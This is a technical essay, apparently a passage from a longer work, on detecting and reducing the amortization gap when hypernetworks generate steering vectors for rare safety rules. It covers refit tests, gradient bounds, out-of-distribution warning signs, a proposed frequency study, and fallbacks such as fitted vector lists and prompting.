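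The second start, from zero, guards against poor optimization. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) plots an example in which gradient ascent reaches a better estimate than the encoder. But a steered model's loss isn't convex, so where gradient descent ends can depend on where it starts. If the fit from zero ends at a much lower loss than the refined vector, the generated vector was a bad place to start, and the experimenter should try more starts. If it ends at a much higher loss, there are probably too few examples, and what the generator learned from other instructions is making up for them.

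It's hard to predict whether a sampler will do better starting from a network's answers or from random points. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) started a standard sampler from a network's answers that two checks had rejected. On two of four problems, the sampler still converged sooner than it did from random points. On the third there was little difference, and on the fourth the random points were faster at first.

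Both fits may be worse than the best vector even when they agree, so a measured gap near zero doesn't show that the generator did well.

If the generator's output depends on the base prompt, the experimenter has to refine a copy of the network instead of a vector. FLAS has more than enough parameters to memorize a few dozen examples, so the experimenter would have to use the validation loss to decide when to stop.

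Good examples are harder to get than computation, since fitting one vector takes a few seconds on a GPU. A language model can write the examples, but it might misread an exception in the same way as the generator, and the test would then miss the error.

### Estimating the gap from one gradient

With the same examples, a single gradient at v₀ gives a range for the gap, under two assumptions about the loss. The loss is smooth with constant b if its gradient never changes by more than b times the distance moved. It is strongly convex with constant m if it curves upwards by at least m in every direction. Then

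‖∇L(v₀)‖² / 2b ≤ amortization gap ≤ ‖∇L(v₀)‖² / 2m

The lower bound comes from taking one step from v₀ against the gradient, with length 1/b times the gradient's. This lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(v₀)‖² / 2b, so the gap is at least that large. The upper bound comes from comparing the loss with a bowl that has the same value and slope at v₀ and curvature m in every direction. The loss curves upwards at least as fast as the bowl, so it can't fall below the bowl's lowest point, which is ‖∇L(v₀)‖² / 2m below the starting loss.

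For example, the loss ½x² + 2y² has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. At the vector (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 4) and its squared length is 17. The bounds put the gap between 17/8 (about 2.1) and 17/2 (8.5). The true gap is 2.5.

The upper bound is probably not much use for steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that some changes to a steering vector have almost no effect on the output. The curvature in those directions is close to zero, so m is too, and the upper bound becomes very large. Nearly flat directions cause the problem, because a tiny gradient can lead to a large improvement far away. A perfectly flat direction does no harm by itself, since moving along it can't lower the loss.

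The loss can also have plateaus. If a generated vector is so strong that the model writes gibberish, small changes to the vector may not affect the loss, so the gradient is near zero even though a much better vector exists. The loss isn't convex there, and the upper bound is false. The lower bound still holds but is close to zero, so it doesn't reveal the gap.

The lower bound depends on b, which the experimenter has to estimate, and an estimate that is too small makes the bound too high. Billa measures something related, the slope, by moving an activation by 1% of its length in ten random directions and recording how much the model's output scores change. But b describes curvature and depends on the most sensitive direction, which ten random directions in the smaller Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would almost certainly miss.

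Noise can also produce a false gap. Suppose the true gradient is zero, but each of its 2,304 components varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average gradient over ten examples would still have a squared length of about 2,304 × 0.01 / 10 = 2.3. To avoid this, the experimenter can compute one gradient from each half of the examples and use the dot product of the two instead of the squared length, since the noise in the dot product averages out to zero.

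Finally, the bounds apply only to a loss that has a gradient, so they don't cover the share of answers that break a rule. The gradient is probably most useful for choosing which of many instructions to put through the full refit test.

### Warning signs that need no examples

#### Distance from the training instructions

A generated steering vector may well fail on an instruction unlike anything in the training data, so one way to detect a gap is to check for such instructions. Statisticians have studied this kind of check for networks that perform Bayesian inference, and *BayesFlow 2* describes it as an integral part of working with them. They use it to detect misspecification, where real data differ from the simulated data the network trained on.

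*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses a summary network to compress each dataset into a short vector. The method adds a term to the training loss so that the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. A test then raises an alarm if the summaries of real data are too far from those of simulated data. Its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of ordinary data.

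They tried the test on a model of Germany's early COVID-19 epidemic, using data from versions of the model with one part removed. From a single time series, the test detected a missing intervention component 99.8% of the time, a missing observation component 79% of the time and a missing group of carriers 63% of the time. With five series, it almost always detected all three. A new safety rule is like a single series, but an operator with several related rules might be able to test them together.

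In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues compared the distance with the network's actual errors. The network used people's reaction times to infer how they make quick decisions, and the researchers replaced 10% of those times with fast guesses, slow lapses of attention or both. They measured the network's error against a standard sampler that they ran separately on each dataset, so this error is close to an amortization error.

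| Reaction times | Distance from training data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| With slow lapses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| With both | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| With fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

Distance and error rise together here, but not everywhere. For a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, the digit 9 was the most distant of the new digits, at 5.7, but had the smallest error (0.75, compared with 0.84 to 0.99 for the others). When the network also received the digit's label, unusual handwriting of familiar digits had a distance of only 0.17 but an error of 0.90, while the digit 9 had a distance of 2.47 and an error of 0.69. So distance detects unfamiliar data well but doesn't reliably rank it by error.

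Li and colleagues used a simpler distance measure and flagged any dataset further from the average than 95% of the training data. This rule flagged 1,502 of 15,000 datasets from an online psychology test. For 827 of these, the network's answers were close enough to the truth that reweighting could correct them. They warn that a small distance doesn't guarantee a good answer.

For a steering generator, the distance would come from an encoder's code for the instruction, so the check can't detect anything the encoder leaves out. In one test by Schmitt and colleagues, a summary of two numbers missed changes in the amount of noise, while a summary of four caught them. This did little harm because the task was to estimate averages, for which the noise level hardly mattered. If an encoder drops the word "unless" from a safety rule, the check will also miss the omission, but the generated vector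 will be wrong.

The check could also miss new combinations. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that checking whether each feature falls within its training range can miss discrepancies in how features combine. For example, "dose", "child" and "unless" may each be common in the training instructions but never appear together. The guide suggests estimating the probability of the whole input instead.

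#### Disagreement between generators

Generators trained from different random starting weights should produce vectors with similar effects for familiar instructions. If the effects differ for a new instruction, at least some of the vectors must be wrong.

Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, used this sign on a galaxy survey. Several networks did about equally well on simulated surveys but gave clearly different answers on the real one, which suggested that the real survey lay outside their training data. The researchers measured disagreement by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of answers.

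For steering, the same measure could compare the model's next-token probabilities when steered by each generator's vectors on the same base prompts. Comparing the vectors themselves would cause false alarms, because very different vectors can have similar effects.

Agreement between generators is weak evidence that they work. Pierre and colleagues transformed their data so that the real survey looked more like the simulations, and their networks then agreed about it. But with that step alone, the networks' answers on surveys from other simulators were still unreliable. When the transformation was pushed further, the networks agreed because they had all stopped using the data and fallen back on the prior. Generators would also agree if they all dropped the same exception or produced nearly the same vector for every instruction.

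#### Instability under paraphrase

"Discuss doses only with clinicians" and "Don't discuss doses with anyone except clinicians" mean the same thing. If the vectors generated from them lead to different behaviour, at least one of the vectors is bad.

The comparison should use the same base prompts for each wording, and preferably next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS's scores for a single instruction had an average standard deviation of 0.427 across answers, which is larger than the variation between the instructions' average scores. A few answers could therefore easily make two equivalent wordings look different.

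A generator that drops the exception from every wording would be stable, so this check would miss it. Reversing the rule might catch it. If the rule becomes "Discuss doses with everyone except clinicians", the model should treat clinicians and parents the other way round. If its behaviour hardly changes, the generator isn't using the word that matters. This test needs a few base prompts but no example responses.

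#### Unusual length, or closeness to the average

A vector much shorter than usual may have little effect, and a much longer one may garble the text. Checking length is useless for HyperSteer's instruction-only variant, whose vectors always have length one. It also misses errors of direction, as in the ridge example, where the generated vector for one rare instruction had an ordinary length but pushed the wrong way. With a generator that responds to the base prompt, a short vector can be correct, because a narrow rule should do nothing on most prompts.

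An operator can also average the generated vectors for a few thousand instructions. If a new vector points in almost the same direction as this average, it may contain little about its own instruction. This check would wrongly flag some vectors, because Sun and colleagues found with HyperSteer that fairly similar vectors can still steer well. For FLAS, low similarity is only weak evidence that a vector is right for its instruction, because the diversity penalty discourages similarity. The check could also miss a vector that suits a related but more common instruction, since that vector could be far from the average.

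#### How many alarms would be real

When large gaps are rare, even a good warning sign will mostly flag instructions that don't have one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 instructions have a large gap, and a sign does as well as Schmitt and colleagues' test did in its hardest COVID-19 case, with a 63% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It would flag about 6 of the 10, along with about 50 of the other 990, so only about one in nine alarms would be correct. The operator would need to run about 56 refit tests instead of 1,000, but would miss about 4 of the 10 instructions with a large gap.

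### How averages hide rare failures

If 1% of instructions fell from a steering score of 1 to 0, the average would drop by 0.01. That drop would be too small to detect in the FLAS results. Jin and colleagues report an average of 1.015 on 100 held-out instructions, with a 95% interval from 0.968 to 1.060, so more than 4% of the instructions could fail completely before the average left that interval. On all 500 of their held-out instructions, the interval narrows to between 0.984 and 1.022, but nearly 2% could still fail completely without the average leaving it.

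Rare types of instruction may not be in the test at all. A type that makes up 1 in 1,000 instructions, like the conditional prohibitions in the earlier example, has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a random test of 100. A random test would need about 3,000 instructions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing the rare instructions deliberately needs far fewer.

#### How many instructions a comparison needs

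Suppose an experimenter wants to compare average scores on rare and common instructions, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation between instructions. FLAS's interval gives an estimate of σ. Half its width is 0.046, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.0235. Multiplying by the square root of 100 gives σ ≈ 0.235. For a difference of 0.1, n is then about 87.

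This calculation assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, instructions that vary independently, roughly normal averages, ten base prompts for each instruction and equal variation in both groups. The last assumption is doubtful. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on only 1,862 instructions, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.389. If scores in both groups varied that much, each group would need about 238 instructions.

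The calculation is also for a single score rather than the gap, which is the fitted vector's score minus the generated vector's score on each instruction. Both scores vary, and if they varied equally and independently, n would double to about 173. n would be smaller than that if instructions that suit one kind of vector tended to suit the other.

Finding the individual instructions that fail takes more base prompts. If the standard deviation between answers is 0.427, the average of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.135. The worst of 100 equally good instructions could then score about 0.34 below the average by chance alone, so the experimenter should retest the worst cases on new base prompts before calling them failures.

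Ten base prompts are also far too few to test a safety rule. If a model follows a rule on all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures.

### A proposed study

The design proposed below tests whether the amortization gap grows when the same safety instructions become rarer in training. Its numbers are starting points.

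**Instructions.** The experimenters write 96 safety instructions, 12 in each of eight categories, such as medicines, weapons and children's privacy. Each category includes simple requirements, prohibitions, and prohibitions with exceptions. To test whether any effect is specific to safety, they also write 96 ordinary instructions with similar structures, such as "Don't mention sport unless the user brings it up".

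**Frequency.** The safety instructions form four groups of 24, each with three instructions from every category. The training data has four versions. In the first, the groups have 0, 1, 10 and 100 examples per instruction. The other versions rotate these numbers, so every instruction has each frequency in one version. The ordinary instructions follow the same rotation, and AxBench's data fill the rest of each training set.

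This design needs fewer instructions and compares each one with itself, so differences in difficulty between instructions can't explain the result. If the change in an instruction's gap between 0 and 100 examples has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 50 instructions are enough to detect an average change of 10 points with 80% power. The instructions beyond those 50 allow for some that no vector can enforce.

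**Missing categories.** Even when an instruction has no examples in the training data, similar instructions may be there. In four more versions, the experimenters therefore remove two whole categories at a time, along with any AxBench instructions on the same subjects. Comparing these results with the zero-example results separates the effect of having no examples from the effect of having nothing similar.

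They train two generators, HyperSteer's instruction-only variant and FLAS, on all eight versions with three random seeds each, for a total of 24 training runs per generator. The instruction-only variant has the clearest reference fit, while FLAS is the stronger generator and can respond to the base prompt.

**Reference fits.** They run the refit test on every instruction. The fit from zero doesn't depend on the generator's training data, so they can reuse it across generator versions. When they compare different kinds of instructions, such as safety rules and ordinary ones, they pair instructions whose reference fits fail about equally often. They group instructions with poor reference fits separately, because most of the loss on those is probably an approximation gap.

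Before any fitting, Billa's linear accessibility measure could help rule out cases where steering is very unlikely to work. Scores from Qwen-1.5B, a small model, correlated at 0.85 with steering effects on Llama-8B. But the measure only works for concepts with a one-token answer, so it would suit few of the safety rules.

For each safety rule, the test set has 100 base prompts that trigger it and 100 similar prompts that don't, including exceptions to the rule. The experimenters count violations and cases where the model applies the rule when it shouldn't. People check a sample of the judge's decisions. The experimenters report the average gap at each frequency, the 95th percentile and the share of instructions with a gap above 20 points. They also retest the instructions with the ten largest gaps on new base prompts.

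They should fix the criteria before training. One possible set, with gaps measured in percentage points of failure, is:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With similar reference fits, the average gap is at least 10 points larger with 0 examples than with 100, for both generators and in most categories, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Generators fail systematically on rare safety instructions |
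| The 95% interval for that difference lies entirely below 10 points for both generators, and removing a category or retesting the worst cases reveals no large gaps | No large systematic failure on rules of this kind |
| The gap grows only when a whole category is missing | Unfamiliar subjects cause the failure, not a shortage of examples |
| The gap grows only for rules with exceptions | Rarity matters when the rule has a difficult structure |
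| The gap grows equally for ordinary instructions | Rarity causes the failure, whether or not the instruction concerns safety |
| The gap is large but the same at every frequency | The generator does badly, but not because the instructions are rare |
| Reference fits fail almost as often as generated vectors | Most of the failure is an approximation gap |

A result between the first two rows would leave the question open. The study also couldn't rule out very unusual failures. Even if none of the 96 safety rules had a large gap, up to about 3% of similar rules could still have one, at 95% confidence.

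## Reducing the gap or avoiding the generator

If the refit test finds a better vector than the generated one, the operator can use that vector instead. Researchers tried this remedy on other shared networks long before steering generators existed, and it can work well when each case comes with its own data. A new safety rule often has no such data, so the operator may have to rely on better training or do without the generator.

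### Refining the first guess

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, combined an encoder with separate optimization. For each input, the encoder outputs starting values λ₀ for the parameters of q. The program then takes K steps of gradient ascent, with step size α:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α · ∇ELBO(λₖ)

Training backpropagates through these steps, so the encoder learns to give starting points from which a few steps lead to a good answer.

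One of their experiments is close to steering, because the model that had generated the data stayed frozen and only the inference method varied. The data were artificial sequences, and the true value of −log p(x) was about 19.63:

| Method | Bound on −log p(x) | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 | 2.14 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 | 2.70 |
| Encoder, then 20 steps | 20.13 | 0.50 |

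The combination removed about three quarters of the encoder's gap. But the codes had only two dimensions, and 20 steps may achieve less on a steering vector with thousands of dimensions.

The gains on real data were smaller. Perplexity on questions and answers from Yahoo fell from 62.5 to 60.4, and the bound for Omniglot characters improved from 90.43 to 90.05 nats. Much of the gain on text seems to have come from a better decoder, and a frozen language model can't improve in that way. When Kim and colleagues took an ordinary variational autoencoder and optimized q separately only at test time, its perplexity fell by just 0.4.

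*Iterative Amortized Inference* replaces gradient ascent with a second kind of shared network. At each step, the network takes the current parameters and their gradient and outputs new parameters. This lowered perplexity on a collection of texts from 323 to 285, and −log p(x) on MNIST from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, but needed more computation than an ordinary encoder. On MNIST, it also reached better estimates than standard optimizers in fewer steps. For steering, a learned optimizer could have its own amortization gap on unfamiliar rules, which plain gradient descent would not have.

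*Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) presents a later method that also uses the intermediate estimates that refinement normally discards. The method consistently did better than plain refinement, but it uses the extra information to train the decoder, so it offers little to someone steering a frozen model.

#### Prediction followed by fine-tuning

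*HyperDreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a more practical example, from image generation. Its hypernetwork takes one photograph of a face and predicts about 30,000 weights that make an image generator draw that person. The prediction gets features such as hair colour right but misses fine details, so the program fine-tunes the weights on the same photograph for 40 steps. The whole process takes about 20 seconds, compared with about five minutes for DreamBooth, which fits each person separately.

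On one measure of resemblance, HyperDreamBooth scored 0.473 and DreamBooth 0.441. A version of DreamBooth limited to 40 steps scored 0.360, which suggests that the hypernetwork's starting point matters a lot. The fine-tuning is also less restricted than the hypernetwork in how it can change the weights, so it may reduce the approximation gap as well as the amortization gap.

More recent systems still benefit from fine-tuning. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists results for four other methods with and without around 100 steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved resemblance to the subject in every case, by 0.076 for the method that started lowest and 0.025 for the one that started highest. However, the images matched the prompt slightly less well for three of the four methods.

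#### What a written rule lacks

In all these experiments, the network's input is also the example used to compute the loss. An image is enough to compute its own ELBO, and a photograph of a face shows what the fine-tuned model should draw. But an instruction such as "Do not give dosage advice for children unless the user is a clinician" contains no base prompts or good responses, so the loss can't be computed until someone writes them.

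A handful of examples might be enough to refine a generated vector, but they could also make it worse. If every example mentions paracetamol, the refined vector may apply the rule only to paracetamol. The operator could penalize moving far from the generated vector, which would preserve what the generator learned from other instructions, but also any mistake it made about this one.

Training a generator to expect refinement can also make it depend too much on the refinement steps. This happened to Kim and colleagues' model before they limited the size of the gradients, and its encoder produced poor starting points. A steering generator with this fault would do worst on rules that come without examples. Training the generator normally and adding refinement only afterward avoids the problem.

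### Changing the training

#### Oversampling

Showing the generator safety instructions more often gives them more weight in the average loss. In the earlier example with 16 conditional prohibitions among 16,000 instructions, training tends not to make a change that lowers the total loss on the prohibitions by 8, because it raises the total loss on the other instructions by about 16. If each prohibition appears three times as often, the reduction counts as 24 and training tends to make the change, which raises the loss on each common instruction by 0.001.

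A modest increase in the share of prohibitions in the generator's training data may have no effect. Gu and colleagues trained a small model on data that included invented biographies, and it learned almost none of them even when they made up 20% of the data, although any threshold for steering instructions may be much lower. Repeating the same few prohibitions also teaches the generator less than writing new ones would, and the generator could memorize the repeated ones.

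#### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Instead of choosing how often each kind of instruction appears, the experimenter can divide the instructions into groups and train on whichever group is doing worst. If Lₖ(θ) is the average loss on group k for a generator with weights θ, the objective is

minimize over θ: max over k of Lₖ(θ)

Suppose training could produce either of these two generators:

| | Common instructions (99.9%) | Conditional prohibitions (0.1%) | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
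|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.002 | 3.0 |
| Generator B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.201 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training selects A, and worst-group training selects B. Choosing B lowers the loss on prohibitions by 1.0 and raises it on common instructions by 0.2. Nearly all of the generator's users would notice only the higher loss on common instructions.

This objective can also concentrate on the wrong group. If even the best vectors leave a loss of 5 on instructions to write in a language the model barely knows, those instructions will always be the worst group, and training will neglect the prohibitions. A better objective for this purpose would subtract Rₖ, the average loss of individually fitted vectors on the same group:

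minimize over θ: max over k of [Lₖ(θ) − Rₖ]

The quantity in brackets is the group's measured amortization gap, so a group that no vector can steer would no longer dominate. Sun et al. and Jin et al. both trained on average loss, so their results don't show how either objective would affect a steering generator.

Oversampling and worst-group training both require collecting safety rules in advance, and anyone who has the rules and examples could fit vectors to them directly. Training a generator on them instead is meant to improve it on rules that nobody has written yet. This will work only if the new rules resemble the collected ones in relevant ways, such as how they handle exceptions.

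#### Regularizing the generator

A fitted image model often starts to ignore the prompt if fitting goes on too long, so experimenters stop early. Stopping a hypernetwork's training early doesn't have the same effect on each output. Shrestha and colleagues instead penalize the squared length of the hypernetwork's output, and found that this often fixed the problem. For steering, such a penalty could prevent vectors strong enough to garble the answer, but it would probably weaken the vectors for rare rules most, as the same kind of penalty did in the ridge example.

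Smoothing has a similar drawback. In 2018, Shu and colleagues found that adding noise to the encoder's input improved log p(x) on test images in all three datasets they tried. On Omniglot it improved by about 1 nat even though the inference gap widened slightly, so the benefit came from the decoder, which has no counterpart when the language model is frozen. In their theory, enough noise makes the encoder give every input the same output. Well before that point, a steering generator might stop distinguishing "only" from "except".

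FLAS's diversity penalty discourages that kind of collapse, but it could also separate a rare rule from a common one it should resemble.

### Fitting a fixed list

Many safety rules are known long before anyone needs them. The operator of a medical chatbot might have 50, on topics such as doses, self-harm and emergencies. For each rule, the operator can write examples, fit a vector, test it and store it. A vector for the smaller Gemma takes up about 9 kilobytes, so all 50 would fit in half a megabyte.

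Fitting so few also takes less compute than training a generator. Even with *LinEAS*, 50 fits would need about 13 hours, compared with 64 GPU-hours to train HyperTransport. Maiorca and colleagues themselves conclude that individual methods "remain competitive on small fixed sets". They recommend HyperTransport mainly for sets of concepts that are large, changing or not known in advance.

For safety, testing matters more than cost. At 300 prompts per rule, showing failure rates below 1% for all 50 rules would take 15,000 answers. That is feasible for a list that changes a few times a year, but not for a vector generated while a user waits. The operator can also include a generated vector among the candidates for each rule and store whichever does best in validation, which gives the operator a chance to reject a bad one.

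Storing a fitted vector for each rule won't help with rules that even the best vector can't enforce. The operator must also decide which vectors to apply to a given request. Adding all 50 at once would be a much larger change than any the tests covered. If the vectors had length one and were perpendicular, their sum would have a length of about 7. Each rule therefore needs a gate, such as the classifiers that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained, and the gate needs examples too. When the language model changes, the operator has to fit and test the vectors again, but can reuse the examples.

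### Rules that arrive at the moment of use

The main objection to a stored list is that it can't include a rule nobody has thought of, but some new rules can be added soon after they are written. If an operator writes a restriction after an incident and expects to keep it, the operator needs a temporary measure only until someone has written the examples and tested a fitted vector. A restriction that a user writes for a single conversation may never get a fitted vector.

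The simplest fallback is to put the rule in the prompt. In tests on unseen ordinary instructions, prompting did better than HyperSteer and nearly as well as FLAS on the larger Gemma. It may also do less damage to the rest of the answer. In an automated comparison on one image generator, Maiorca and colleagues found that 83% of prompted images were faithful to the original request, against 70% of HyperTransport's. When both images were faithful and the judge had a preference, however, it chose HyperTransport's version of the concept 70% of the time. None of these tests involved rules with exceptions, but a prompt gives the language model the rule's full wording, whereas a generator may lose part of it.

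A developer could also use the prompt and a generated vector together. The main experiments on HyperSteer, FLAS and HyperTransport compare steering with prompting but don't test the combination. Suppose the prompt alone fails on 20% of the requests that trigger a rule and the vector alone fails on 30%. If the failures were independent and either method could enforce the rule without the other, the combination would fail on only 6% of these requests. If both methods fail on the same confusing requests, the rate could stay at 20%. It could also rise, because a vector that steers the wrong way might make the model break a rule it would have followed with the prompt alone.

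The operator could instead use the generated vector by default and switch to prompting when a warning sign appears. Li and colleagues tested a comparable procedure in Bayesian inference, sending the network's rejected answers to slower methods, but their results are limited evidence of how well it would work for steering. The calculation below uses the earlier example, in which 10 of 1,000 rules have a large gap and the warning sign flags 63% of those and 5% of the rest. It assumes invented failure rates of 60% for generated vectors on the ten large-gap rules, 10% for generated vectors on the others, and 25% for prompting on all rules.

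| Policy | Failures on the 10 bad rules | Failures on the other 990 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the generated vector | 60% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Switch to prompting after a warning | 38% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Switching to prompting after a warning makes the average slightly worse, because most warnings are false alarms and prompting is weaker than the generator on the rules they wrongly flag. Switching is still better if failures on the ten bad rules are much more harmful, or if prompting works about as well as the generator on ordinary rules.

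Turning the vector off without replacing it is rarely safe, since it restores the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent. For the most dangerous subjects, the operator could have the model decline every related request until someone has tested a fitted vector. Some people with legitimate questions would then get no answer, including the clinicians the dosage rule exempts.
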